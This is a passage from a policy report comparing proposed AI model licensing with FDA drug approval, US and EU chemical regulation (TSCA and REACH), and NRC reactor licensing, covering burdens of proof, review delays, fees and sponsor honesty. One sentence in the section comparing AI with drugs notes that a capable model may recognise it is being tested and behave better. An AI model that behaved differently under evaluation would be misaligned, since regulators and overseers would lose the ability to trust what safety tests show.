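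The reviewing agency might be too small. Suppose developers submit fourteen models a year and the agency can review ten. If each model must wait for approval, eight are in the queue after two years, and the next developer to apply waits almost ten months. If the law instead allows release once the deadline passes, four models a year are released without a completed review. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if it does not finish in time.

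A legislature can shorten the queue by reviewing only models that are substantially more capable than ones already approved, or by using outside verifiers. Evaluators inside the companies would also help by doing much of the work while the model was still in training. Romney's bill would have let the new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and borrow staff from other agencies. All of this costs money, but a few months' delay costs developers far more than the salaries of a few dozen examiners, so they might well accept a fee that paid for faster reviews, as drug companies have.

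## Drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration

Drug companies pay for faster reviews because they cannot sell a new drug until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The default is the opposite when a company first wants to test a drug in people. The company sends the FDA its plans and can begin if it hears nothing for 30 days.

### Thirty days, then the trial begins

The company running the trial, known as the sponsor, files an investigational new drug application with FDA. Under federal regulations (published online in the eCFR), if FDA takes no action, doctors may start giving the drug to volunteers 30 days after FDA receives the application.

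To prevent this, FDA must impose a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way. For a Phase 1 trial, the first in humans, the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of injury, unqualified investigators, misleading information for the doctors involved, and too little information from the sponsor to assess the risk. This last ground makes FDA's duty to raise a specific concern fairly easy to meet, because the agency can cite missing information without showing that the drug is dangerous. In Phases 2 and 3, which test whether the drug works, FDA can also impose a hold because a trial's design is clearly deficient for its stated purpose.

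Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before putting a trial on hold. It can impose the hold by telephone with a brief explanation, but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. If the sponsor sends a complete response, FDA must answer within 30 days. The trial stays on hold even if FDA misses that deadline, because FDA's silence no longer counts as permission once it has objected.

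By contrast, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse if the Secretary of Commerce took no further action. Under FDA's rules, Anthropic would at least have received a brief reason in June, though the written explanation could have arrived after the eighteen-day suspension ended.

The lenient default makes sense at this stage. A Phase 1 trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to the risk, and doctors watch them closely. Nobody could produce evidence of safety in humans if the law required it before the first human trial.

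### What the sponsor must show before sale

After the trials, the sponsor files a new drug application. The eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* gives FDA 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If FDA considers it incomplete, the sponsor can meet informally with the agency and then insist that it review the application anyway.

The regulation sets a review period of 180 days, which FDA and the sponsor can agree to change. In practice, FDA aims to decide within ten months for most drugs and six for priority drugs. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the ten or six months now start after the 60-day check, so an ordinary review takes about a year. If FDA is late, the drug stays off the market.

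The FDA can refuse approval if tests show that the drug is unsafe, or if they "do not show" that it is safe. It can also refuse if the sponsor lacks "substantial evidence", meaning adequate and well-controlled studies showing that the drug has its claimed effect. The sponsor therefore has the burdens of production and persuasion, and an inconclusive trial counts against the sponsor. The FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials, though since 1997 the law has allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence.

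| | Before human trials | Before sale |
|---|---|---|
| If FDA does nothing | The trial may start after 30 days | The drug stays off the market |
| What the sponsor supplies | Enough information to assess the risk to volunteers | Evidence of safety, and substantial evidence that the drug works |
| What FDA does to say no | Imposes a clinical hold | Sends a complete response letter |
| When FDA must give reasons | Briefly at once, in writing within 30 days | In the letter |

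Under the regulation, the written plan for a well-controlled study should state the objective and the proposed method of analysis. This makes it harder for a sponsor to collect the data first and then choose whichever analysis looks best. The study should also compare the drug with a control, such as a placebo, another dose or an established treatment.

Sponsors can also find out what FDA wants before paying for the largest trials. When Phase 2 ends, the two sides meet to try to agree on the objectives and design of the Phase 3 studies, and FDA records any agreement in minutes. If the sponsor then runs the studies as agreed, FDA must presume that their objectives and design are sufficient for approval, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise. The presumption does not cover the results, which can still be bad. This arrangement is close to the advance commitment that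 Henry and Ottaviani recommend.

### The complete response letter

If the FDA decides not to approve an application in its present form, it sends a complete response letter. The letter must describe all the specific deficiencies the agency has found and, when possible, recommend how to fix them. If the data are plainly inadequate, the FDA can send the letter before inspecting the factory or reviewing the label, so the sponsor may learn of further problems later.

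The sponsor can then fix the deficiencies and resubmit, withdraw the application, or request a hearing on whether there are grounds for refusal. A resubmission starts a new review of two or six months, depending on how FDA classifies it. If the sponsor does nothing for a year, FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

The FDA used to send either an "approvable" or a "not approvable" letter. It agreed to use a single kind of letter as part of the goals attached to user fees (FDA, 2004), and made the change in *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (FDA, 2008). The current letter must be specific, but the sponsor still bears the burden of persuasion. A patent examiner must first build a case against an application, whereas an FDA reviewer can write that a trial was too small and leave the sponsor to run a bigger one.

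The FDA can also consult committees of outside experts. Studies reviewed in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* found that the agency usually follows the committees' advice. When it doesn't, it is usually more cautious than the committee.

### Who pays for the trials and the reviewers

The sponsor pays for the trials. *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Moore et al., 2018) estimates the median cost of a trial that supported approval at $19 million.

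The sponsor also pays a fee when it applies. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data and half that for one that does not. OpenAI's revenue over about an hour would cover the larger fee. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each approved prescription product, with some exceptions and a limit of five of these annual fees per application.

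Fees paid for $1.36 billion (77%) of the drug review programme's $1.76 billion cost in fiscal year 2025, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The programme employed the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff, compared with about 125 staff at the EU's AI Office.

A small business can ask FDA to waive the fee for its first application. In 2025, FDA granted the equivalent of ten full waivers. Drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt too, and altogether 43% of that year's applications, weighted by the size of the fee, paid no fee. An AI licensing law would favour established companies much less if its fees were based on ability to pay.

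It might seem that FDA has a financial reason to approve drugs, since approved drugs pay annual fees. But a formula in the law sets the total that FDA aims to collect, so another approved product mainly reduces what each of the others pays. FDA also pools the money, and an applicant does not get its fee back because the reviewers said no. Taxpayers must contribute a minimum amount before FDA can spend the fees at all. (The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, bills applicants by the hour.)

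The agency depends more on the industry as a whole. Every five years Congress has to renew the fees that companies pay, and FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry before each renewal. The current law expires on 30 September 2027. BIO (2026), a trade group for biotechnology companies, says that officials in earlier cycles prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as the deadline approached. BIO has a reason to stress the danger because it wants Congress to renew the fees. Still, an agency that could lose three-quarters of a programme's budget will probably listen carefully to the companies that fund it.

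### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

Congress introduced the fees in 1992 because FDA reviews were slow. According to FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the money paid for more reviewers to clear a backlog, and in return the agency accepted performance goals. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

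Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA's decisions had started to bunch just before its review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs that FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label.

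If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10% of the deadline drugs were withdrawn. But withdrawals are rare, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could have been small or very large.

Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA immediately prepared a rebuttal. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data from a longer period and again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suggested that reviewers might be hurrying the last stages, such as agreeing on the label and on how to manage known risks.

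Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reply that this data set contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting the errors and adding the variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link. They worked at FDA, which gave them good access to the records but also a stake in the result.

The claim that approvals bunch just before the deadline is more convincing than the claim that the deadline makes drugs less safe. A difficult application is more likely to take all the available time, and a drug that is difficult to assess may also be more likely to cause trouble later, however long the reviewers spend on it. Drugs approved near the deadline could therefore have more safety problems even if the deadline did not cause them.

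Even if the deadlines did some harm, the benefits of faster reviews may have outweighed it. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their deliberately pessimistic estimate of the loss from drugs later withdrawn was about 56,000 years of life. The comparison would be very different for a product that could cause a catastrophe before anyone withdrew it.

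These deadlines affected FDA even though missing one did not allow the drug to be sold. An AI licensing law could therefore keep models off the market by default and still put reviewers under pressure to approve them. FDA has recently promised some companies reviews of only one or two months. Representative Jake Auchincloss complained to FDA's commissioner that the agency had not explained how it chose the first nine recipients in October 2025.

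### Keeping the sponsor honest

FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis of a trial instead of relying on the sponsor's summary, because the sponsor submits data on individual patients. The sponsor also submits detailed case records for anyone who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event. During the trials, it must report deaths and dropouts every year, so it has less opportunity to hide them at the end.

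FDA also usually knows how many studies there were. A sponsor needs an investigational application before it starts a human trial in the United States, so the agency learns of the trial before the sponsor has any results to withhold. FDA can refuse approval if the sponsor omits a report of a study it sponsored without explaining why. An FDA reviewer can compare the application with the list of trials, whereas Milgrom's buyer had to guess how many unfavourable results the seller had left out. Trials that a company runs entirely abroad are harder to track.

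FDA officials can inspect the sponsor's records, the factory and the clinics that ran the trial, and refusing an inspection is a ground for denying approval. The FDA's draft guidance *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002) explained that the agency could also halt a study if an investigator had submitted false information.

The health department's inspector general (2007) estimated that FDA inspected only about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005, but inspectors can choose the sites that matter most. In *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007), David Ross, a former FDA reviewer, describes a visit to the doctor who had enrolled the most patients in an antibiotic trial, more than 400 in one small Alabama city. She had fabricated data, and a court sentenced her to 57 months in prison. Ross also reports that FDA managers later let an advisory committee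 discuss the trial without telling its members about the fraud.

FDA can refuse an application that contains an untrue statement about an important fact. In the opening example, refusal alone would not deter concealment, because the developer would lose only the 20 it hoped to gain, and deterring it required a loss of about 200.

FDA has a potentially large penalty for misconduct. Under a 1991 policy on fraud and untrue statements, now called the Application Integrity Policy, the agency can stop reviewing a company's other pending applications if a pattern of misconduct puts its data in doubt. Reviews resume only after FDA is satisfied that the data are valid. In 2009, FDA used this policy against an Indian factory owned by Ranbaxy, a maker of generic drugs. In 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to crimes that included making false statements to FDA, and agreed to pay $500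 million in criminal and civil penalties. Individuals can also face up to five years in prison for knowingly lying to a federal agency.

An AI regulator could easily copy this policy. It might matter little to a developer with one model, but a large developer always has another on the way, and delaying that model by a few months could cost more than any fine in the state laws.

### What companies left out of their press releases

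For decades the public rarely saw complete response letters, in which FDA explains why it has turned a drug down, so investors and patients depended on the company's account. Lurie and colleagues, who worked at FDA and could read the confidential letters, compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases in *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs and Associated Public Announcements from Sponsors* (BMJ, 2015).

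The letters contained 687 statements about deficiencies, and the press releases matched only 93 of them, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and 13 press releases matched nothing in the letter. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one of those companies mentioned it.

These companies had given FDA the data, under threat of prison for lying, but left most of the unfavorable results out of what they told everyone else. California's disclosure law relies heavily on what developers publish, and OpenAI appears to have the same habit, since 27 of its more than 80 incidents are public.

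FDA began publishing complete response letters (CRLs) in July 2025, starting with more than 200, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. It has also published letters about drugs it has not approved. In RAPS's *FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors* (2026), the lawyer Eva Temkin argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks FDA's own regulations. The law firm Covington & Burling has filed a petition in which it questions the agency's authority and objects that sponsors have no say in what is redacted. FDA was still revising its disclosure policy in September, according to IntuitionLabs (2026).

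Publishing the letters should help other companies avoid the same mistakes, and it makes a misleading press release risky. Officials reviewing AI models would need to redact more, because a letter explaining exactly how a model helps with a nerve agent would help people trying to make one.

### Would this work for AI?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied the FDA as a model for AI oversight in *Safe before Sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023). It recommends that developers of the most capable models be required to show that a model is safe before releasing it, and that oversight continue throughout the model's life. Regulators would evaluate important safety evidence themselves, helped by outside evaluators with proper access to the model, and mandatory industry fees would cover part of the cost.

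Some AI evaluations already resemble drug trials, including the nerve-agent test that compares volunteers with and without the model. The developer and the regulator could agree beforehand on the task, the number of volunteers and the result that would count as dangerous. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% with it, the trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Both sides would know beforehand that a trial with 20 people in each group would probably be inconclusive, whether or not the model helps.

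FDA also warns in its regulations that if a new drug performs like an established one, both may work or neither may. Likewise, Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models could mean that all the models were harmless in this respect or that all were dangerous.

The analogy is weaker for a model as a whole. The FDA judges a drug's safety for the uses on its proposed label, such as lowering blood pressure in adults at a stated dose. A general model can write poems, debug software and give chemistry advice, and it has no equivalent of a dose. A regulator could approve a model for listed uses only, but the people the regulator worries about most will ignore the list. Doctors can also prescribe an approved drug for conditions not on its label, but they are usually trying to help the patient.

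AI models also differ from drugs in who is at risk. A drug mostly harms those who take it, one patient at a time. If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. FDA accepts this partly because it can spot the cases after approval and change the label or withdraw the drug. One user of a model might harm thousands of people who never used it before any such pattern appeared. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which a drug cannot do.

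Models also change after release. A drug's active ingredient stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, and the company needs permission for important changes to how it makes the drug. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and users can connect it to tools that did not exist when testing ended. FDA has faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. It lets a manufacturer submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test each one, then make those changes without a new application. This works if the manufacturer can predict what will change. A model developer can promise to repeat its chemistry trial after every major update, but it cannot write a test in advance for an ability that nobody expected the model to acquire.

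## Chemicals: the US Toxic Substances Control Act and the EU's REACH regulation

A drug company must give FDA its evidence before it can sell a drug. In 1976, the United States chose the opposite rule for most other chemicals, such as solvents and flame retardants. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company could make a new chemical without testing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to find reasons to stop it. Thirty years later, the European Union adopted REACH, a regulation that requires companies to supply safety data before they sell a chemical. Many of the same companies make the same substances under both laws, so comparing the two comes close to an experiment, though an imperfect one, on who should investigate.

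### Ninety days and no tests

Under the 1976 act, a company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The notice described the substance, its uses and the amount the company expected to make, and included any test results the company already had. If EPA did nothing in those 90 days, the company could begin production.

Only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found that 67% contained no test data of any kind.

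Companies had little reason to do better. A test could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a chemical company, unlike Grossman's apple seller, could usually sell its product without disclosing a result. If it tested and found a substantial risk, it had to tell EPA immediately. A good result gained it little, because most chemicals got through review without one.

If EPA had too little information at this stage and the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, it could propose an order restricting production until the company supplied data. By 2005 its reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. In over 1,600 of these cases the company withdrew its notice, often because EPA had asked for tests and the company doubted that sales would cover the cost. Nobody ran the tests, so it is unknown how many of the withdrawn chemicals were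 dangerous.

Outsiders could rarely check EPA's work. About 95% of notices contained information that the company claimed was confidential. EPA challenged about 14 such claims a year, nearly all of which the companies then withdrew. EPA picked the claims it thought most doubtful, but a weak claim still had little chance of being challenged.

### Evidence needed to get evidence

EPA's position was much worse for the 62,000 chemicals that were already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. It got stuck in a circle:

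1. To make companies test a chemical, EPA had to issue a formal rule.
2. To issue the rule, it had to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.
3. The best evidence that a chemical may be dangerous usually comes from testing it.
4. Companies had no duty to test until EPA had completed step 2.

The act did offer a way round step 2. EPA could show instead that companies made the chemical in large quantities and that people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. But for that, EPA needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with the chemical, by what route and for how long, and it had to estimate most of this. If companies did not volunteer the studies and exposure records they already had, EPA needed a separate rule to collect them. (The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand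 a developer's existing test results with a letter.)

EPA officials told GAO that a testing rule took between two and ten years. By 2005 the agency had issued such rules for 185 chemicals, about seven a year. At that rate, it would have needed more than 8,000 years to cover the original 62,000. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) found that in the first 15 years after the act passed, EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals and assessed 13 of them.

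Public data were missing even for chemicals that companies made or imported in large amounts. In 1998 EPA checked 2,863 chemicals with annual production or imports above a million pounds. It looked for six basic kinds of public data, the minimum for a first look at a chemical's hazards. Only 7% of the chemicals had all six, and 43% had none.

EPA tried negotiating with companies instead. In 1984 a federal court ruled that the agency could not replace testing rules with informal promises from companies, so in 1986 it switched to signed agreements that it believed it could enforce. These covered about 60 chemicals by 2005, and testing usually began within a year. Under a voluntary programme that started in 1998, companies agreed to provide basic data on most high-volume chemicals but refused for about 300. Voluntary cooperation therefore produced far more data than EPA's legal powers had, but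 the companies decided which chemicals to leave out.

### The asbestos ruling

Even if EPA obtained good evidence, it had to justify any restriction in court, and its attempt to ban asbestos shows how hard that was.

EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 the agency issued a staged ban on almost all asbestos products. It expected the ban to save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

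Manufacturers sued and won. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that asbestos is toxic but held that EPA had not justified the ban. Under the act, EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" requirement that would adequately control the risk. The court said EPA therefore had to work out the costs and benefits of a total ban and of each less burdensome option, such as warning labels, and show that the less burdensome options would not be enough. EPA had compared only two situations, a ban and no further regulation.

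The court also held EPA to a standard of "substantial evidence" in its record, which the judges considered stricter than the "arbitrary and capricious" test. The FRONTIER Act would use the "arbitrary and capricious" test for orders against AI models.

Some of the court's criticisms were fair. EPA had not studied whether putting asbestos-free replacement brakes in cars designed for asbestos brakes would cause more road deaths, although a study it had commissioned raised the question. Some likely substitutes were also carcinogens. And some parts of the ban were much more expensive than the average cost per life saved suggested. Banning asbestos shingles, for example, would have cost $72 million to $106 million per life.

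EPA had also weakened its case by counting only lives saved before 2000, even though asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. The judges refused to let it compensate by citing later benefits that it had not estimated.

The ruling was so discouraging because nearly every criticism called for more work by EPA. The manufacturers had to produce credible evidence that substitutes might be harmful, but did not have to prove that anyone could use asbestos safely. Once they produced that evidence, EPA had to weigh the danger of the substitutes against the danger of asbestos, product by product.

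The part of the ban that survived mostly covers new uses of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. Existing uses, which were exposing people, largely continued. Rothschild (2024) writes that the act was long considered a dead letter after this defeat. In 2009 another report titled *Chemical Regulation* found that EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals as unreasonable risks since 1976. It noted that the EU and several other countries had largely banned asbestos, and repeated GAO's advice that Congress should reduce the evidence EPA needed.

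### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress rewrote the act in 2016, with support from both parties. Before then, a company could start manufacturing a new chemical if EPA did not act within 90 days. EPA must now make a formal finding on the risk of every new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. If EPA misses the 90-day deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

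The reform also lets EPA order tests when it needs the results for a review, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous, though it must explain why it needs them. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to leave costs out when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. EPA still considers costs when it chooses a remedy.

By 2024, EPA had also raised the fee companies pay for a new-chemical notice from at most $2,500 to $37,000 for all but small businesses. The new fee is still under 1% of what FDA charges for a new drug application with clinical data.

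However, Congress did not require a minimum set of test results with each notice, so a company can still submit one with no toxicity data. EPA could previously let such a chemical through by doing nothing, but now it has to reach a conclusion about it. If EPA orders a test that takes a year, it cannot meet a 90-day deadline.

### The queue

EPA has typically finished less than 10% of its reviews within 90 days, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). At a House hearing in January 2026, an industry witness said that over 80% of active reviews had passed the deadline and 60% had been pending for more than a year (Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026)).

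The figures for active reviews make the typical wait look longer than it is, because slow cases stay open longer. If EPA received two notices a week and always finished one in ten weeks and the other in two years, about 91% of its open cases at any time would be slow ones, although half of all applicants would get an answer in ten weeks. Even so, waits of over a year are clearly common.

Another witness said companies filed 593 notices in 2015 and 154 in 2025, a fall of about three-quarters. Industry blames the delays and says new chemicals now appear first in other countries. The higher fee may also have put some companies off. Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, told the same hearing that EPA had approved the overwhelming majority of new chemicals since the reform.

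Industry chemist Richard Engler complained to the Senate in March that EPA restricts the vast majority of new chemicals, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). Engler and Woodruff could both be right if EPA usually approves new chemicals with conditions.

They disagree more about the cause of the delays. Engler blames vague wording in the law, not a lack of data. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, pointed out that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year. Those departures must have added to the delays, but they cannot fully explain them, because GAO first published its under-10% figure in February 2023.

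### A second defeat in the same court

In September 2026 an appeals court ruled for the first time on a restriction EPA had issued under the 2016 reform, and EPA lost again, according to K&L Gates' *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026). The case concerned the solvent methylene chloride. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, EPA had found that 47 of the 53 uses it examined posed an unreasonable health risk, according to National Law Review's *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (2026). The Biden administration then made a single finding for the chemical as a whole and in 2024 banned most uses.

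The Fifth Circuit vacated both EPA's methylene chloride rule and the finding behind it. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* explains that EPA must judge each use separately and consider workers' protective equipment. The judges also criticised EPA for basing its short-term exposure limit on one study of twelve people without adequately explaining why it set aside other studies. They held that the act contains no precautionary principle and that an "unreasonable" risk standard must allow some risk.

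Lawyers at Bergeson & Campbell call this the most influential decision under the act since the asbestos case (*Recent Federal Developments for October 2026*, National Law Review, 2026). EPA can now get test results more easily, but it still has the burden of persuasion for taking an existing chemical off the market, and this court has set that burden high.

### Proposals to amend the act

Both chambers of Congress published draft amendments to TSCA in early 2026. Under the House draft, EPA could treat a new chemical as a possible unreasonable risk only if the harm was "more likely than not" to occur, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). EPA would review only the uses the company listed. It could also exempt a chemical for an activity that another OECD country had approved.

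The Senate draft would replace a finding that a chemical "will not present" an unreasonable risk with one that it "is not likely to", according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. Both changes would speed up reviews, since it is hard to be certain a chemical is safe without data. But a "more likely than not" test would leave EPA unable to act on a 40% chance of serious harm, whereas a 2% chance justified withholding an AI model in the opening example.

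Neither draft has become law. EPA's authority to charge the fees expires on 11 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Congress may renew it this month but probably won't act on the larger changes, and Democrats will control both chambers from January (National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026)).

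### "No data, no market"

REACH, by contrast, requires a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Otherwise the company may not sell it in the EU. The article that sets this rule is titled "No data, no market". The rule applies to old substances as well as new ones, although companies had until 2018 to register the last of the old ones. By then they had registered more than 20,000 substances.

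The more a company makes, the more it has to find out. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main information added |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Basic properties, skin irritation, genetic mutations, effects on water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day animal study, screening for reproductive harm, effects on fish, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study, effects on unborn animals, long-term effects on water life |
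| Over 1,000 | Further reproductive studies and, for some substances, a cancer study |

Tonnage is a rough guide to exposure but does not measure toxicity, so a company that makes 900 kilograms of a very toxic substance does not have to register it. Like the computing thresholds for AI models, tonnage has the advantage of letting a company work out its obligations in advance.

ECHA checks that a dossier is complete but does not approve most substances. If the company hears nothing to the contrary within three weeks, it may go ahead. America also let companies proceed if the regulator did not object before 2016, but REACH requires them to file the data first. Companies need specific permission to use substances on a list of especially worrying ones, such as some carcinogens. For other substances, the authorities have to make the case for a restriction.

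Congress's reform put the burden on EPA to reach a conclusion on each new chemical, but did not require companies to submit data up front. The EU's reform did require companies to do so, but did not require anyone to reach a conclusion.

### Sharing the bill

REACH makes companies that sell the same substance submit the main data together, since separate animal tests for each company would be wasteful and cruel. A newcomer may not repeat a test on vertebrate animals if someone else has already done it. It must ask the owner for the study and pay a share of the cost, which must be "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory". If the companies cannot agree on how to split the cost, they pay equal shares.

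Suppose three companies split the cost of a €150,000 study and pay €50,000 each. When a fourth registers, its equal share is €37,500, and each of the others gets €12,500 back. So the first company to test shares the cost with rivals that register later. Twelve years after the study is submitted, newcomers can use it for free.

The drawback is that all four companies depend on the same study. If it is poor, all four registrations are poor, and none of the companies has much reason to pay for a better study.

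AI developers could not share results in this way, because each trains a different model. They could share the cost of designing a test, such as the harmless stand-in tasks for the nerve-agent trial, and a small developer could then pay a fraction of that cost to use it.

### Full dossiers, thin evidence

The three-week check covers whether each section of the dossier contains something, and the regulation explicitly excludes any judgement of whether the data are good enough. A company can fill a section with a new test, or argue that the test is unnecessary or that results for a similar substance will do. These arguments are often reasonable and reduce animal testing, but they are much cheaper than a study.

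Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and its environment agency examined the dossiers for substances registered at 1,000 tonnes a year or more, which ought to be the most thorough. In results published from 2015 onwards, at least a third of the dossiers did not meet one or more of the requirements checked. The agencies could not settle many other cases without a closer look, because the company had offered an argument instead of a test.

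In its own compliance checks, ECHA has also had to ask for missing information in most of the dossiers it has examined closely. It tends to pick dossiers that look doubtful, so the failure rate among all dossiers is presumably lower. The law originally required ECHA to check only 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, and the Commission raised the minimum to 20% in 2020.

When ECHA finds a poor dossier, it drafts a decision listing the tests it wants. The company can comment, and national authorities can propose changes. The final decision sets a deadline, which may be years away if a test must follow several generations of rats. The company can appeal, which suspends the decision. If the company ignores the decision, ECHA cannot fine it and has to refer the matter to national authorities, some of which are stricter than others. The substance normally stays on sale throughout. Carlos de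 Prada, a Spanish campaigner against toxic products, says in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) that more than ten years can pass between the first identification of a dangerous substance and a restriction.

The Commission had been promising since 2020 to revise REACH, but an internal review board rejected its draft in September 2025. In April 2026 Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that there would be no proposal, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission will amend the technical annexes instead, which could still lead to more data on low-tonnage substances. The registration procedure will apparently not change, so ECHA will probably have to work with its existing powers. El HuffPost's *La Comisión Europea entierra la reforma de los químicos peligrosos* reports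 that manufacturers were relieved and that environmental groups considered the decision a broken promise.

### Which law works better?

| | US act before 2016 | US act since 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests due before production | None, unless EPA acted | None fixed, but EPA can order them | Set by tonnage |
| If officials do nothing | Production may start after 90 days | The company waits | Sales may start three weeks after filing |
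| Who pays for tests | The company, once EPA has justified them | The company | All registrants of the substance |
| Main complaint | No data | Long waits | Poor data |

REACH has clearly put more safety information in front of officials than the 1976 act did. But the burden of production may not account for the whole difference between 20,000 registered substances and 185 testing rules. The 20,000 figure does not count new tests, since a registration may contain old studies, including ones that companies carried out for the voluntary American programme.

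The laws differ in other ways. REACH exempts most polymers from registration, and the American act has separate systems for new and existing chemicals. ECHA was set up to run REACH and collects registration fees, whereas EPA's existing chemicals office had to take on the work added by the 2016 reform and has recently lost staff. The American delays might be much shorter if EPA had twice as many toxicologists. Neither the number of dossiers nor the length of the queue measures whether fewer people have become ill.

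The quality of the evidence is easier to compare. The EU already required basic tests on new chemicals, while EPA relied on computer models that predict a substance's behaviour from its molecular structure. In 1993, EPA and the EU compared EPA's predictions with the European test results for the same chemicals. According to GAO, the predictions were good at identifying substances that break down slowly in the environment and worse at identifying those that break down quickly. In a later study by the manufacturer PPG, EPA's models predicted the toxicity of certain polymers to trout very accurately but were wrong about their toxicity to algae in around a quarter of cases. Requiring the trout test would have added little to EPA's predictions, but requiring the algae test would have corrected many errors.

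## Nuclear licensing in the United States

EPA could not order tests on an old chemical until it had some evidence of risk or exposure. Staff engineers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, need no such evidence to ask a company for more information about a proposed reactor, and the company cannot expect a licence until it answers. Members of the public can also raise concerns, but only if they meet a written standard, which defines a specific concern more precisely than any of the AI laws and bills do.

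### Questions from the staff

A company that wants to build or operate a reactor files a safety analysis and an environmental report. NRC engineers read both and send the company written requests for additional information, which they can do without suspecting that anything is wrong. In a good request, the engineer identifies a passage, explains what is missing and cites the regulation that makes the missing information relevant.

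The company normally has 30 days to reply unless the NRC sets another deadline. The NRC's *Rules of Practice for Domestic Licensing Proceedings and Issuance of Orders* allow officials to deny an application because the applicant failed to supply information. Officials can also wait, since a new reactor may not operate without a licence. But an existing reactor can keep running until the NRC decides on its renewal, if the operator applied early enough.

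Oklo, a start-up then chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman, applied in March 2020 to build a very small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. In January 2022 the NRC denied the application because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which parts of the plant were important for safety. The NRC did not find that Aurora was dangerous, and it did not need such a finding to deny the application.

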